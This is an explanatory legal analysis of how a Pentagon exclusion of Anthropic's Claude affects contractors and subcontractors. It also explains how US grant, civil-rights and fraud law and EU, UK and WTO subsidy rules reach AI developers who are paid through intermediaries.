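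Prime contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors. Some contractors asked whether any supplier further down used Claude, and whether the subcontractor planned to adopt it. Others asked the subcontractor either to certify that a full audit of its systems and suppliers had found nothing from Anthropic, or to admit to using Anthropic's products and commit to removing them by a fixed date. A company working for several prime contractors might receive several different forms in a week. Many questionnaires cite the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer can have serious consequences.

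These forms can demand much more than the government's own rules do. The FAR has a clause for exclusion orders under the 2018 law, numbered 52.204-30, which works in steps:

1. The prime contractor searches SAM.gov for new orders at least once every three months.
2. If it finds one that could affect its supplies, it makes a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has delivered or used the banned product under the contract. The clause says that this does not require an audit.
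3. If it finds the product, it reports within three business days, giving details such as the supplier, the item and any steps it has taken.
4. It sends more information about those steps within another ten business days.

Subcontractors, including those selling commercial products, have to accept most of the clause but not the quarterly search requirement. A prime contractor that insists on a "comprehensive audit" is therefore demanding more of its subcontractors than the FAR requires of anyone.

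### Whether the clause covers a section 4713 decision

Lawyers disagree about whether the Anthropic designation triggers these duties, because the 2018 law created two procedures. In one, an interagency council recommends an exclusion, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence issues an order. In the other, section 4713, which Hegseth used, the head of an agency acts alone on that agency's own purchases.

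The FAR clause defines an exclusion order by referring to the council's regulations, which deal with the council's procedure. On a strict reading, that definition does not include a section 4713 decision, so a contractor would not have to search for one or report Claude within three days unless its contract or a contracting officer required it.

The broader reading treats both procedures as parts of one law that the FAR clauses put into effect. Mayer Brown adopts this reading cautiously, writing that the designation "may trigger" the duties. After the September ruling, National Law Review more firmly advised defence contractors to treat the "Anthropic FASCSA order" as "an active compliance requirement".

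The strict reading fits the clause's definition better, but it gives a contractor little practical protection, because section 4713 lets the department direct contractors to leave a source out of their subcontracts. Reporting Claude voluntarily is also much less trouble than a dispute over a missed report. The choice of reading matters more for a company that signs nothing and receives no instructions, because on the strict reading its duty to look for Claude has not begun.

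### One contractor, five uses

A hypothetical contractor builds software for the Air Force and for hospitals. Claude runs inside the maintenance software the company delivers to the Air Force, and the company's hospital chatbot also runs on Claude. Its engineers use Claude to write code for both kinds of customer, and the company rents spare office space to Anthropic.

| What the contractor does | Contract-only ban | Company-wide ban | No-dealings ban |
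|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers Claude in the Air Force software | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Uses Claude to write the Air Force code | Barred by the current order | Barred | Barred |
| Uses Claude to write the hospital code | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Runs the hospital chatbot on Claude | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Rents an office to Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

The left column shows the law under section 4713 as of early December 2026. The middle column shows what a rule worded like section 889 would do, though nobody has imposed one on Claude. The right column follows Hegseth's post, which Lin struck down.

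Code written for the Air Force is the difficult case, because the Pentagon told contractors not to use Anthropic's products in its work, and writing the code is part of that work. The contractor would have a better defence under section 3252, because the rules for that law exclude equipment a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", which could include a coding assistant that the Air Force never asked for.

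The contractor also has to decide what to do with code Claude has already written. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. The engineers may have no record of which lines Claude wrote. If replacing that code delays the project, Mayer Brown advises keeping records of the extra work, because the contractor may be able to claim the cost from the government.

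General business systems don't fit clearly into any one row. If the company uses Claude to summarise emails, for example, and some of them are about the Air Force contract, that use supports federal work but isn't part of the product. A careful contractor would ask the contracting officer about it before certifying anything.

The company could avoid these questions by giving its engineers separate tools for each customer, but it would then need two sets of accounts, training and checks. It might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether, especially if a prime contractor asks on a form about future plans to use it. Anthropic would then also lose the hospital business, which the order does not cover.

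## Who counts as a recipient under US funding law

Most conditions on federal grants apply only to a "recipient" or "subrecipient", so a developer that earns grant money without being either is generally not bound by them. An exclusion order can reach further, keeping a developer's products out of government work even if the developer has signed no agreement. Grant rules, civil rights statutes and fraud law each have their own test for what they cover, so a payment can fall under fraud law but not the other two.

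### Subrecipient or contractor

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the general rules for federal grants, and most agencies adopt them. Section 200.331 of OMB's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024) requires a university or other pass-through entity to decide, for each agreement, whether the organisation it pays with grant money is a subrecipient or a contractor. In that decision, "the substance of the relationship is more important than the form of the agreement", so calling a document a "service agreement" does not by itself make the organisation a contractor.

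A subrecipient typically makes decisions about the programme or chooses who gets help from it, and the university judges its performance by whether the programme met its goals. A contractor typically sells the same thing to many buyers in a competitive market, and its product is incidental to the programme. No single sign is decisive, and an agreement can show signs of both. A company can be a subrecipient under one agreement and a contractor under another.

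Two of the listed signs are circular. A subrecipient is responsible for following the programme's requirements and a contractor is not, but the university is trying to work out whether those requirements apply. If it has already picked a label, it will write the agreement to match, and the two signs will then confirm its choice. It learns more from who makes the scientific decisions and what counts as success.

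### A university that pays a developer twice

Suppose a university has a $3 million federal grant to study how language models can help chemists plan experiments. In the first year, it buys $60,000 of model access from an AI developer at its published price. In the second year, it pays the same developer $400,000 to join the research. The developer's scientists help choose which reactions to test, train a version of the model on the laboratory's results, and write up the findings with the university.

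| Sign | Model access | Joint research |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to study | The university | Both |
| How the university judges the developer | Whether the service works | Whether the research meets the grant's goals |
| Who else buys the same thing | Many customers | Nobody |
| Its place in the project | A tool | Part of the research |
| Likely answer | Contractor | Subrecipient |

As a contractor, the developer owes the university little beyond what it sold. If it is a subrecipient instead, the university has to check that it is not barred from federal funding, pass on the requirements of the federal award, assess the risk of fraud, review its reports and secure access to its records. The university also has to report the subaward, which puts the developer's name in the public data. Because companies are not subject to the single audit requirement, the university must arrange its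 own checks on the developer's spending.

A subrecipient generally may not profit from the grant, which gives developers a strong reason to prefer being classed as contractors. Suppose $200,000 of the joint research budget pays for computing at list prices. At Anthropic's average serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, providing it would cost the developer about $30,000. If the developer sells the computing as a service, it keeps the other $170,000, but as a subrecipient it could claim only the $30,000 and a share of its overheads.

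The university also has a reason to call the work a service, because it then avoids subrecipient monitoring. The agency may never notice, because it has no direct legal relationship with subrecipients or contractors and only has to monitor how the university oversees its first-tier subrecipients.

Some duties depend on the work a developer does, not on how it is classified. Federal research awards normally require the university to include the government's patent terms in any agreement for research, at any tier. If the developer made an invention during the joint project, it could usually keep the patent, but the government would get a free licence to use the invention. That licence would not give the government the model's weights. An ordinary sale of model access does not include these patent terms.

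Custom work is harder to classify. If the developer trains a custom version of its model to the university's specification for a fixed price, it is probably still a contractor, because other customers buy similar work and the university makes the scientific choices. If the developer also chose the data and interpreted the results, it would look much more like a subrecipient.

When a university buys a model through a cloud provider, the cloud provider is the contractor and the developer is its supplier, so the university does not have to classify the developer.

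### Recipients and beneficiaries in the Supreme Court

Several civil rights statutes apply to organisations that receive "federal financial assistance". These statutes usually do not apply to a seller when an agency buys a model for its own staff, because the agencies' regulations under them generally exclude procurement contracts. They matter when the government funds someone else's work, such as a university's research.

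Grove City College refused direct federal aid, but some of its students paid their fees with federal grants. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the grants made the college a recipient under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. Congress had created the grants to help pay for college, so it was sending money to colleges through their students. The Court contrasted the grants with welfare payments, which people can spend as they like.

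Under this reasoning, a developer paid by a cloud provider would probably not be a recipient. When a university spends a research grant on Claude through AWS, Congress meant the grant to support the research, not AWS or Anthropic. The answer could change if Congress funded vouchers like Shanghai's, which small companies can spend only on AI models. A developer that redeemed such vouchers would be in much the same position as the college. But if a cloud provider redeemed them and later paid the developer out of its own revenue, the cloud provider would be more likely to be the recipient.

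The Court also held that Title IX covered only the college's financial aid programme, the part of the college that received the money. Congress overturned this part of the ruling in 1988 by passing the Civil Rights Restoration Act over President Reagan's veto. The act extends the duties to an entire university if any part of it gets federal aid. But it covers a whole company only if the aid goes to the company as a whole, or if the company's main business is education, health care, housing, social services or parks. Otherwise it covers only the plant or separate site that gets the aid. A developer that took a grant for one laboratory would therefore probably have to follow these rules only there, even if people everywhere used the resulting model.

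In *Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* (1986), disabled passengers argued that airlines were recipients because federal grants paid for runways. The Court disagreed, 6–3, because airport operators had received the money and the airlines only benefited from what it built. The majority compared funding conditions to the terms of a contract, which bind an organisation because it chose to accept the money. The dissenters thought the airport grants and the airlines' business were too closely connected to separate.

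A developer is in the airlines' position if it rents space in a data centre that a public grant helped to build, or if a cloud provider pays it a share of sales to grant-funded universities. The majority's reasoning fits this situation well, because the developer usually cannot tell which customers are spending public money and so cannot refuse it.

Congress responded within months by passing the Air Carrier Access Act, which bans airlines from discriminating against disabled passengers regardless of who paid for the runways. It could likewise regulate AI developers directly, without having to show that they had received federal funds.

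*National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Smith* (1999) is the closest match to a cloud provider's payments. Renee Smith, a volleyball player, sued the association that runs most American college sport under Title IX after it refused to let her play as a graduate student. She argued that the association received federal aid because universities with federal funding paid it dues. The Court ruled unanimously that the dues showed, at most, that the association benefited indirectly from federal aid. Nobody had alleged that the universities paid their dues with federal money earmarked for that purpose.

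Cloud providers likewise pay developers from revenue that mixes federal money with other customers' money, so the developer would very probably not be covered. A developer would have the most trouble avoiding coverage if a grant had a budget line for its model, since that money is earmarked, but it could still argue that it had sold a service at the market price.

Under these rulings, a company can easily benefit from public money without accepting its conditions, as long as another organisation takes the grant. But a rule that covered everyone who benefited would be much worse, because it would make every supplier of every university a recipient, including diploma printers.

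### False claims sent to an intermediary

Fraud law applies further down the funding chain. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

In 2008 the Supreme Court made the act harder to use against subcontractors. It ruled in a case about Navy destroyers that a subcontractor that lied to the prime contractor was liable only if it meant the government itself to pay. Congress rewrote the definition of a claim the next year. A demand for money sent to a contractor, grantee or other recipient now counts if it meets two conditions:

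1. The recipient is to spend the money on the government's behalf or to advance a government programme or interest.
2. The government has provided some portion of the money, or will reimburse the recipient for some portion of it.

The Supreme Court applied the new definition in *Wisconsin Bell, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025), a case about E-Rate, which subsidises internet and telephone services for schools and libraries. A private nonprofit runs the programme's fund, and telecommunications companies must by law pay in nearly all of the money. Todd Heath, an auditor, accused Wisconsin Bell of overcharging schools. The company replied that the money was not the government's.

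All nine justices sided with Heath on this point because the government had provided at least a "portion" of the money when the Treasury moved more than $100 million into the fund, according to SCOTUSblog's *Wisconsin Bell, Inc. v. United States, ex rel. Todd Heath*. The Court did not decide whether the companies' compulsory payments would have been enough without the Treasury's money. Morgan Lewis' *New Supreme Court FCA Decision Avoids Thorny Claim Questions* (2025) describes this as a narrow ground that left the full reach of the act unsettled.

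The ruling matters for shared computing programmes that mix public and private money, such as NSF's planned regional hubs. If a hub kept all its money in one account, a false invoice for computing could count as a claim even though most of the money was private. If it kept public and private money in separate accounts, the seller could argue that none of the money it requested came from the government.

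An invoice from a cloud provider to a university for grant-funded model use fairly clearly counts as a claim, so billing for tokens that nobody used could bring liability. It is much less certain that the developer's invoice to the cloud provider counts. The cloud provider usually pays that invoice from its general revenue under one agreement for all customers, and would have a good argument that it was not spending the money on the government's behalf.

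The government has an easier route to the developer, because the act also covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. Suppose a developer tells a reseller in writing that it never trains on government data, knowing this is untrue, and the reseller then bills an agency. The developer could be liable even if it never invoiced or contracted with the government, provided that the lie mattered to the agency's decision to pay. The act does not help against a developer that made no statement or promise, so the written attestations that GSA's AI clause encourages could matter more than their modest wording suggests.

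### Spending limits once a grantee holds the money

Congress restricts how agencies spend their appropriations, but many of these restrictions stop applying when the money reaches a grantee. GAO confirmed this in *Legal Services Corporation* (2026), a decision about a federally funded nonprofit that gives grants to legal aid groups. It found that its earlier rulings on how agencies may use appropriations did not apply with equal force to a legal aid group spending its grant, and that the grant agreement mattered instead.

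An agency usually has to commit its money within a fixed period, often a single year. Awarding a grant to a university meets that deadline, and the university can then spend the money over the life of the project. Competition rules depend on who is buying. An agency buying model access has to follow federal purchasing law, but a university spending a grant follows its own purchasing procedures and the simpler standards in OMB's rules.

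Congress or the agency can apply a restriction to grant recipients by writing it into the statute or the award. Section 889, the law against Huawei and ZTE equipment, has a separate part that stops grant recipients from buying the equipment with federal grant or loan money, because the ban on agency purchases would not have covered them. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic covers contracts, so a university with an Army research grant could apparently still use the grant to pay for Claude unless its award forbids this.

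An agency cannot use this freedom to escape limits on itself. In the same decision, GAO noted that agencies cannot avoid restrictions on their appropriations by bargaining with a union, and the same principle applies to grants. If the law bars an agency from buying Claude, it may not give a university a grant to buy accounts for the agency's staff, because that would be a purchase for the agency's own use and subject to the same limits. The university may buy Claude for its own chemists under a genuine research grant, even if the agency later reads the results. The cases in between depend on who asked for the work and who will use it.

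### Conditions on a recipient's other activities

A recipient has to accept many conditions on the work the government pays for, but conditions on the recipient's other activities can conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The leading case concerned money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress barred groups from spending the money to promote prostitution, and nobody challenged that condition. It also required most groups that took the money to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some feared that this would alienate governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were among the people they were trying to help. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement, 6–2. The Court held that the government may decide which activities its programme will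 pay for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

The government had offered to let a separate affiliate stay neutral, but the Court found this inadequate. If the public saw the affiliate as distinct, the group still could not express its own view, and if the public associated the two, the group would look hypocritical. In a second ruling in 2020, the Court held that foreign affiliates operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the government could impose the condition on them.

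As a rough guide, a federal agency that awards a developer a research grant could require the model used in the project to answer questions about dangerous chemicals, because that requirement defines the work the agency is paying for. But the agency could not require the company to publicly endorse the government's policy on military AI.

The government has a strong precedent for requiring funding recipients to sell to the military on the same terms as other customers. A federal law cuts off much of a university's funding if any part of it, such as the law school, denies military recruiters the access it gives other employers. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), because it regulated what universities did and left them free to criticise the military. Congress could probably write a similar condition for AI developers.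 A developer might argue that a model's refusals express its maker's values, but it would have to persuade a court that selling software is speech.

Agencies acting without Congress have less power. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the proposal to rewrite the grant rules, acknowledges that an agency generally needs statutory authority to attach substantive conditions to a grant. Inside Government Contracts' *Grants and Cooperative Agreements* describes a case in which local governments sued over conditions that the administration added to homelessness and transport grants after awarding them. All of these limits protect organisations that have to accept a condition to get the money, and a developer that is only a beneficiary has no such condition to challenge.

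### The proposed Uniform Grants Regulation

OMB and 41 agencies published the proposal on 29 May 2026. It would turn OMB's rules, formally guidance to agencies, into a binding Uniform Grants Regulation. Several of the changes would affect organisations that receive grant money through an intermediary.

| Subject | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to a parent, subsidiary or other affiliate | No specific rule | The payer must classify each as a subaward or a contract |
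| Fixed-amount subawards | Up to $500,000 with the agency's approval | Banned |
| Unreported subawards | A breach of the award's terms | Named as a reason to end the award |
| Damage to the government's reputation by a subrecipient | No specific rule | The agency may end the subaward or the whole award |
| Pausing an award at the agency's discretion | No general provision | Up to 90 days, or longer by agreement |

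The rule on affiliates would close a gap. If a developer's subsidiary won a grant and paid its parent to do half the research, it could no longer treat the payment as an internal transfer. In *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026), the law firm Akin expects corporate groups to need formal subawards between their own companies. That is probably right for research. But if the subsidiary paid its parent only for model access, it could classify the payment as a contract, which would keep it out of the subaward data. The rule would not have covered OpenAI Public Sector LLC's Pentagon agreement either, because that was a prototype agreement, not a grant.

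The ban on fixed-amount subawards would make developers more reluctant to become subrecipients. With a fixed-amount subaward, a developer can agree on a price for a piece of research and deliver it without accounting for each cost. OMB is right that these awards are harder to oversee, but without them a developer would have to document its costs, including the cost of running its models, which most developers keep confidential. Many would probably insist on being contractors or stay out of the project.

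The reputation clause is the most troubling of these changes. The university would have to make sure that a subrecipient did nothing that could "significantly damage the reputation" of the university, the agency or the federal government. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, notes that OMB gives no example of such damage. The agency could end the entire grant over a developer's behaviour, so a university with a large grant would have good reason to avoid any developer arguing publicly with the government, as Anthropic was in March 2026. If officials counted public criticism as damage, the clause would also penalise speech outside the funded work, which the Supreme Court forbade in 2013.

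The proposal would also let agencies end discretionary grants that no longer served their priorities or "the national interest". It would broaden a similar power they have had since 2020 and would not require them to hear an appeal. A university that lost its grant this way would have to stop its subawards and contracts for the same work as far as the law allowed, so a developer could lose the income without having done anything wrong.

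It is unclear whether OMB has the authority to bind grant recipients directly. It relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it set financial management "policies and requirements" to lead the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), the law does not expressly extend that power to parties outside the executive branch, and no federal court appears to have ruled on the question. Binding recipients directly might change little in practice, since NSF has applied OMB's later amendments to its grantees even though it has not updated its own regulations since 2014.

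Section 157 of the stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September bars OMB from finalising the proposed rule, or a "substantially similar rule", through 11 December 2026. OMB had planned for it to take effect on 1 October. BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension* (2026) notes that OMB may keep working on the text and that agencies may still use termination powers already written into their awards.

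Some agencies have not waited for OMB. More than 100 organisations complained to Congress on 5 November that the Education Department and NSF had proposed rules mirroring OMB's, and that four other agencies, including NASA and the Energy Department, were trying to add parts of OMB's rule to their grant policies, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). OMB, which had received at least 164,000 comments, consulted tribal governments a few days later, as Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) had announced.

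Congress had not extended the block by 5 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB has asked for another stopgap law that would run until 31 March. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that Representative Joe Courtney expects one to last into March. Neither article mentions Section 157. If Congress renews the funding but not the block, OMB can finalise the rule from 12 December, although grants awarded before the rule takes effect would generally stay under the current rules.

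## When subsidy law treats an advantage as passed on

American grant conditions bind recipients and subrecipients, but subsidy law focuses on which companies benefited. In the European Union (EU), a company may have to repay public money that the government paid to someone else.

### The EU test for aid

EU countries generally may not give state aid unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, has approved it or an exemption applies. A measure is state aid only if it meets every condition in the EU treaty's definition. The *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016) explains these conditions.

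The support must come from state resources, which include regional and city budgets, public companies' money, and tax that the state chose not to collect. Money that EU institutions award directly, without national authorities having a say, generally does not count. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centres with up to €10 billion of public support, according to Omni's *EU satsar 10 miljarder euro på AI-datacenter*. The national governments' share would count as state resources, but money straight from EU programmes probably would not.

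The support must also give a selective advantage, meaning a benefit that certain companies or industries would not have had under normal market conditions. A cut in the tax rate for every company is not selective, but a grant to one data-centre owner is. Only an organisation that sells goods or services can receive aid in this sense. The rules do not apply to a university that uses a public supercomputer for independent research, but they do apply if it rents the same machine to companies.

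Finally, the support must be liable to distort competition and affect trade between EU countries. This condition is easy to meet, because the Commission does not have to show that either effect is large or has already happened. The exceptions are mostly local services that few foreigners would use, such as swimming pools, small hospitals and ski lifts. Cloud computing and AI models are easily sold across borders, so support for them will almost always meet the condition.

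### The market-price test

Most disputes over a deal between a government and a company are about whether the company gained an advantage. It gained none if a private party would have accepted the same terms, so the Commission compares the government with a private investor, lender, seller or buyer in a similar position, using only what the government knew when it made the decision. A city that lends to a data-centre owner at a low rate cannot defend the rate by pointing to the jobs it hoped for, since a private lender would not have counted them. The city also cannot defend the loan by showing that it later turned out to be profitable.

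Governments can show in several ways that a deal was on market terms:

- Private investors took part at the same time, on the same terms and with real money at stake. The Commission accepted one deal in which private investors supplied a third of the equity, and rejected another in which they supplied only 10%.
- The government bought or sold through an open tender without special conditions. A tender in which companies compete for the smallest subsidy does not qualify, because the winner still gets a subsidy.
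- Similar private deals had similar terms. For a loan with no good comparison, the Commission publishes a reference rate that can stand in for the market rate when officials calculate the grant equivalent.

In rare cases, a government purchase at a normal price can still be aid because the government doesn't need what it buys. In 1999 EU judges found that public authorities in Spain had bought travel vouchers from the ferry company P&O without really needing them, and treated the whole payment as aid. A government that bought 50,000 AI licences for an office of 5,000 people would raise the same question.

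A later case made this argument harder to win. Sardinia offered money to its airport operators, which paid airlines to fly more routes to the island. The Commission decided that the airlines had received unlawful aid, and the EU's lower court, the General Court, agreed. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned both decisions for Volotea and easyJet. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice sets aside the two judgments* (2022), the General Court was wrong to treat the region's policy aims and its use of private airport operators as reasons to skip the market-price test. It was also wrong to infer an advantage from the lack of a tender and of a genuine need for the services. The Commission had to show that the airlines would clearly not have got a comparable deal from a normally careful private operator.

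Under the Sardinian ruling, a developer's contract with an intermediary is not suspect merely because the intermediary is publicly funded. The Commission has to examine the contract's terms. A developer that charged a subsidised cloud company its usual price would have a good defence.

### How decoder buyers subsidised broadcasters

An indirect advantage reaches a company other than the company or person the state paid. Almost every subsidy has such side effects. A grant for a data centre, for example, brings extra business to builders and electricians. Under the Commission's notice, these side effects count as aid only if the design of the measure channels them towards "identifiable undertakings or groups of undertakings", judged by what the government could foresee at the time. The notice's example is a subsidy that people can spend only on the products of certain companies.

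The leading case concerned an Italian scheme that in 2004 paid households €150 towards a digital television decoder, within a budget of €110 million. Italy renewed the scheme in 2005 with the same budget but cut the payment to €70. The subsidy covered decoders for terrestrial and cable broadcasts but not for satellite, and the satellite broadcaster Sky Italia complained. In 2007 the Commission found that the scheme was unlawful aid to terrestrial and cable companies offering pay television, and told Italy to recover it. Mediaset, a terrestrial broadcaster, challenged the decision.

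In *Mediaset v Commission* (2011), the European Court of Justice rejected Mediaset's argument that a payment to consumers could never be aid to a company. The treaty has an exemption for social aid to individual consumers, which would be pointless if such payments could never be aid. The General Court had already found that the decoder subsidy helped terrestrial broadcasters build an audience, a crucial part of their business, while limiting their costs. It didn't matter whether the broadcasters would otherwise have paid for the decoders themselves.

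Italy's 2006 scheme shows how much the exclusion of satellite mattered. It covered decoders for every kind of broadcast as long as they used open standards, and the Commission approved it. Decoder manufacturers also gained from the earlier schemes, but the Commission did not object to this because any manufacturer could benefit.

Finding an indirect advantage was much easier than measuring it. Nobody could directly observe how many viewers Mediaset had gained because of the subsidy, and the Commission left the calculation to Italy. The European Court of Justice (2014) confirmed that the Italian court hearing the dispute could not question the finding of unlawful aid but could calculate the amount as zero.

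AI vouchers raise the same issue. Suppose an EU country gave start-ups vouchers for use on any company's AI model. Developers would sell more, but the scheme would favour none of them, so its effect on them would resemble the effect on decoder manufacturers. If the start-ups could spend the vouchers only on models from companies based in that country, the scheme would match the notice's example and probably be indirect aid to those companies. A seemingly neutral rule could have the same result if only one developer could meet it.

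### A €100 million grant to a cloud company

Computing is priced by the hour, so in principle an investigator can measure how much of a subsidy a cloud provider passes on to its customers. Suppose an EU country gives a cloud company €100 million. The company then sells developers 40 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one AI chip used for one hour) at €1.50 each when the market price is €2.50. The developers save €1 per chip-hour, so €40 million has passed on to them and €60 million has stayed with the cloud company.

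| Figure | Evidence that would prove it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million grant | The grant agreement and payment records | The company may have accepted costly duties in return |
| 40 million chip-hours | Usage logs that match the invoices | Some hours may have gone to affiliates |
| €1.50 price | Contracts, invoices, and records of rebates and free credits | Another contract may contain part of the price |
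| €2.50 market price | What unsubsidised providers charged for the same chip, volume and contract length | Large customers pay less than the list price |
| €40 million passed on | The figures above, and documents linking the discount to the grant | The company might have offered the discount anyway |
| €60 million kept | The company's accounts and its forecasts with and without the grant | The figure is a remainder, so it contains every other error |

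The market price is the figure most likely to be wrong. If customers who commit to 40 million hours normally pay €2.00, only €20 million has reached the developers and the intermediary has kept €80 million. If they normally pay €1.50, the developers have received only an ordinary volume discount. An investigator should therefore look for contracts of similar size and length signed in the same months, since computing prices change quickly.

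The grant may also have lowered the market price. If the new data centre added enough capacity to cut the price from €2.70 to €2.50 for everyone, the developers are €1.20 an hour better off, or €48 million in total. The additional €8 million comes from a price cut that also benefits customers of other cloud companies, so the Commission would probably class it as a side effect and leave it out.

The €60 million is not necessarily all profit, because the company may have spent it on a site in a poor region that it would otherwise have avoided. If that site cost €30 million more than the company's first choice, it is only €30 million better off in economic terms, although the Commission would normally still count the full grant as aid.

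### Who has to repay

If the country paid the €100 million without the Commission's approval, and the Commission later finds that the aid breaks the rules, the country must recover it with interest. Who must repay does not depend on who ended up with the benefit. The Court of Justice established this in a case about an Irish tax on air passengers, which was €8 lower on some flights than on others. The General Court had ruled that Ireland should recover only what the airlines had kept, because they might have passed some of the benefit to passengers through cheaper tickets. The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2016 and held that Aer Lingus and Ryanair owed the full €8 for each passenger, whatever they had done with the advantage, according to KPMG (2016). A journal article on the ruling is titled *The Passing-on Defence Catapulted Out of State Aid Law*.

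On this reasoning, a cloud company that received an unconditional grant and chose to cut its prices would owe all €100 million. The developers would probably owe nothing, because the company, not the state, decided to give them the discount.

The answer changes if the grant agreement required the company to sell to particular developers at €1.50. The state would have designed the measure to benefit those developers, so the Commission could treat the €40 million as aid to them and the €60 million as aid to the cloud company. If the company had passed on the whole €100 million, it would have been "a mere vehicle", in the notice's words, and would not normally count as a recipient.

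An intermediate case arises when a government awards a grant with no price condition, knowing that one developer has already reserved the whole building at a discount. The notice covers conditions that exist in fact as well as in law, so the Commission would have a reasonable case against the developer. A minister's public hope that the grant would make computing cheaper would be much weaker evidence, because it does not identify a particular beneficiary.

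Whether an advantage is passed on does not matter if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, because EU law can treat legally separate companies as a single economic unit and therefore as one recipient. The main signs of a single unit are a controlling share and close organisational and business links. Google trains Gemini and runs its own cloud, so aid to its cloud business would very probably be aid to Google as a whole, whatever one part charges the other. Amazon's stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic is far from control, so the price Anthropic pays for Amazon's computing would matter.

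The Commission can order a country to recover aid from the company that received it, from other companies in the unit that benefited, or from the whole group, according to the European Commission's *Recovery Notice* (2019). The Commission has ten years to act from the day the company received the aid. The country then usually has four months to get the money back, and must do so even if the company is in financial difficulty.

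Selling a business does not necessarily end its duty to repay unlawful aid. If new owners buy the company's shares, the company still owes the money, and if it merges, the surviving company does. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha could therefore leave Cohere owing the repayment if Aleph Alpha had received unlawful aid from a German authority.

A sale of assets is harder to judge, because the company that received the aid may be left as an empty shell. The Commission considers whether the buyer is continuing the same business. It looks at how much of the business moved, the price, whether the owners are the same, the timing of the sale and its commercial logic, but these factors don't all have to point to continuity. A buyer that pays the market price in an open tender is less likely to be treated as having received the aid, since the price should include the aid's value.

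The Slovak chemical company NCHZ had received about €4.8 million of unlawful aid and went into administration. One buyer acquired its assets and immediately sold them to Fortischem. Lexxion's *How Can Incompatible State Aid Be Passed-on from one Company to another* explains that the Commission told Slovakia to recover the aid from Fortischem, because the sale had not reflected market conditions and Fortischem was continuing NCHZ's business. A developer that bought the data centre of a failed cloud company could likewise have to repay unlawful aid the cloud company had received.

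### The UK version

After leaving the EU, the UK replaced the bloc's rules with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. The Act covers financial help that a public authority gives "directly or indirectly" from public resources, if it benefits particular enterprises on better terms than the market would offer and could affect competition, trade or investment. The Act treats enterprises under common control as one, so a group cannot collect the small-subsidy allowance of £315,000 over three years separately for each subsidiary.

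In November 2025 the UK government announced plans for cheaper electricity for data centres in some of its AI Growth Zones, the areas where it wants more data centres built. To show that the discount had reached a developer renting space in one of these data centres, a challenger would need evidence similar to that in the cloud example.

The UK differs most from the EU in enforcement. British subsidies do not need a regulator's approval. The Competition and Markets Authority reviews some of the largest ones, but its advice is not binding. A competitor that objects has to go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can order recovery. If no competitor sues in time, nobody may examine whether the benefit reached a developer.

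### Trade rules and the limit to goods

The subsidy agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets countries challenge each other's support for industry. It has two separate tests for an intermediary.

The first applies when a government "entrusts or directs" a private body to give the support, such as by ordering a bank to lend to a failing manufacturer. In a 2005 ruling on the rescue of the South Korean chip maker Hynix by its creditors, the WTO's Appellate Body said that a government entrusts a private body by giving it responsibility for a task, and directs it by exercising authority over it. Encouragement alone is not enough, though threats or inducements can be evidence of direction. In the cloud example, the government would be directing the company if it ordered it to charge €1.50, but not if it only hoped for lower prices.

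The second test applies when a government subsidises one company and a different company makes the exported product. If the two are unrelated and negotiate at arm's length, the investigating country has to prove that the benefit passed from one to the other. The Appellate Body applied this rule to Canadian timber in 2004. Canadian provinces had charged companies little for the right to cut trees, and some of those companies sold logs to independent sawmills. The United States could not assume that the sawmills had paid too little for the logs.

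The United States has its own rules for countervailing duties, which are extra import taxes that offset foreign subsidies. To count a subsidy on an input from an unrelated supplier, the Commerce Department must find that the manufacturer paid less for the input than it would have in an arm's-length deal, and that this significantly affected its costs. To judge the effect, the department multiplies the input's subsidy rate by the input's share of production costs. It presumes that a result above 5% is significant and a result below 1% is not. If a foreign government subsidised AI chips by 10% of their price, and chips made up 70% of the cost of a server, the result would be 7%, which the department would presume to be significant.

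Commonly owned companies face a different rule. The department first looks for cross-ownership, meaning that one company can use another's assets in essentially the same way as its own. A majority of the voting shares is normally enough to show this, and a large minority stake sometimes is. Even then, the department attributes one company's subsidy to the products of another company in the group only in certain situations, such as when both make the product under investigation, when the recipient is the parent, or when the recipient makes an input mainly for the other's product. It also does so when the recipient transfers the subsidy to the other company.

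This rule is narrower than the EU's single economic unit concept, because the Commerce Department requires a connection to a particular product as well as to the group. The difference makes sense because the Commission has to decide who should repay, while the department has to set a percentage duty on a shipment of goods.

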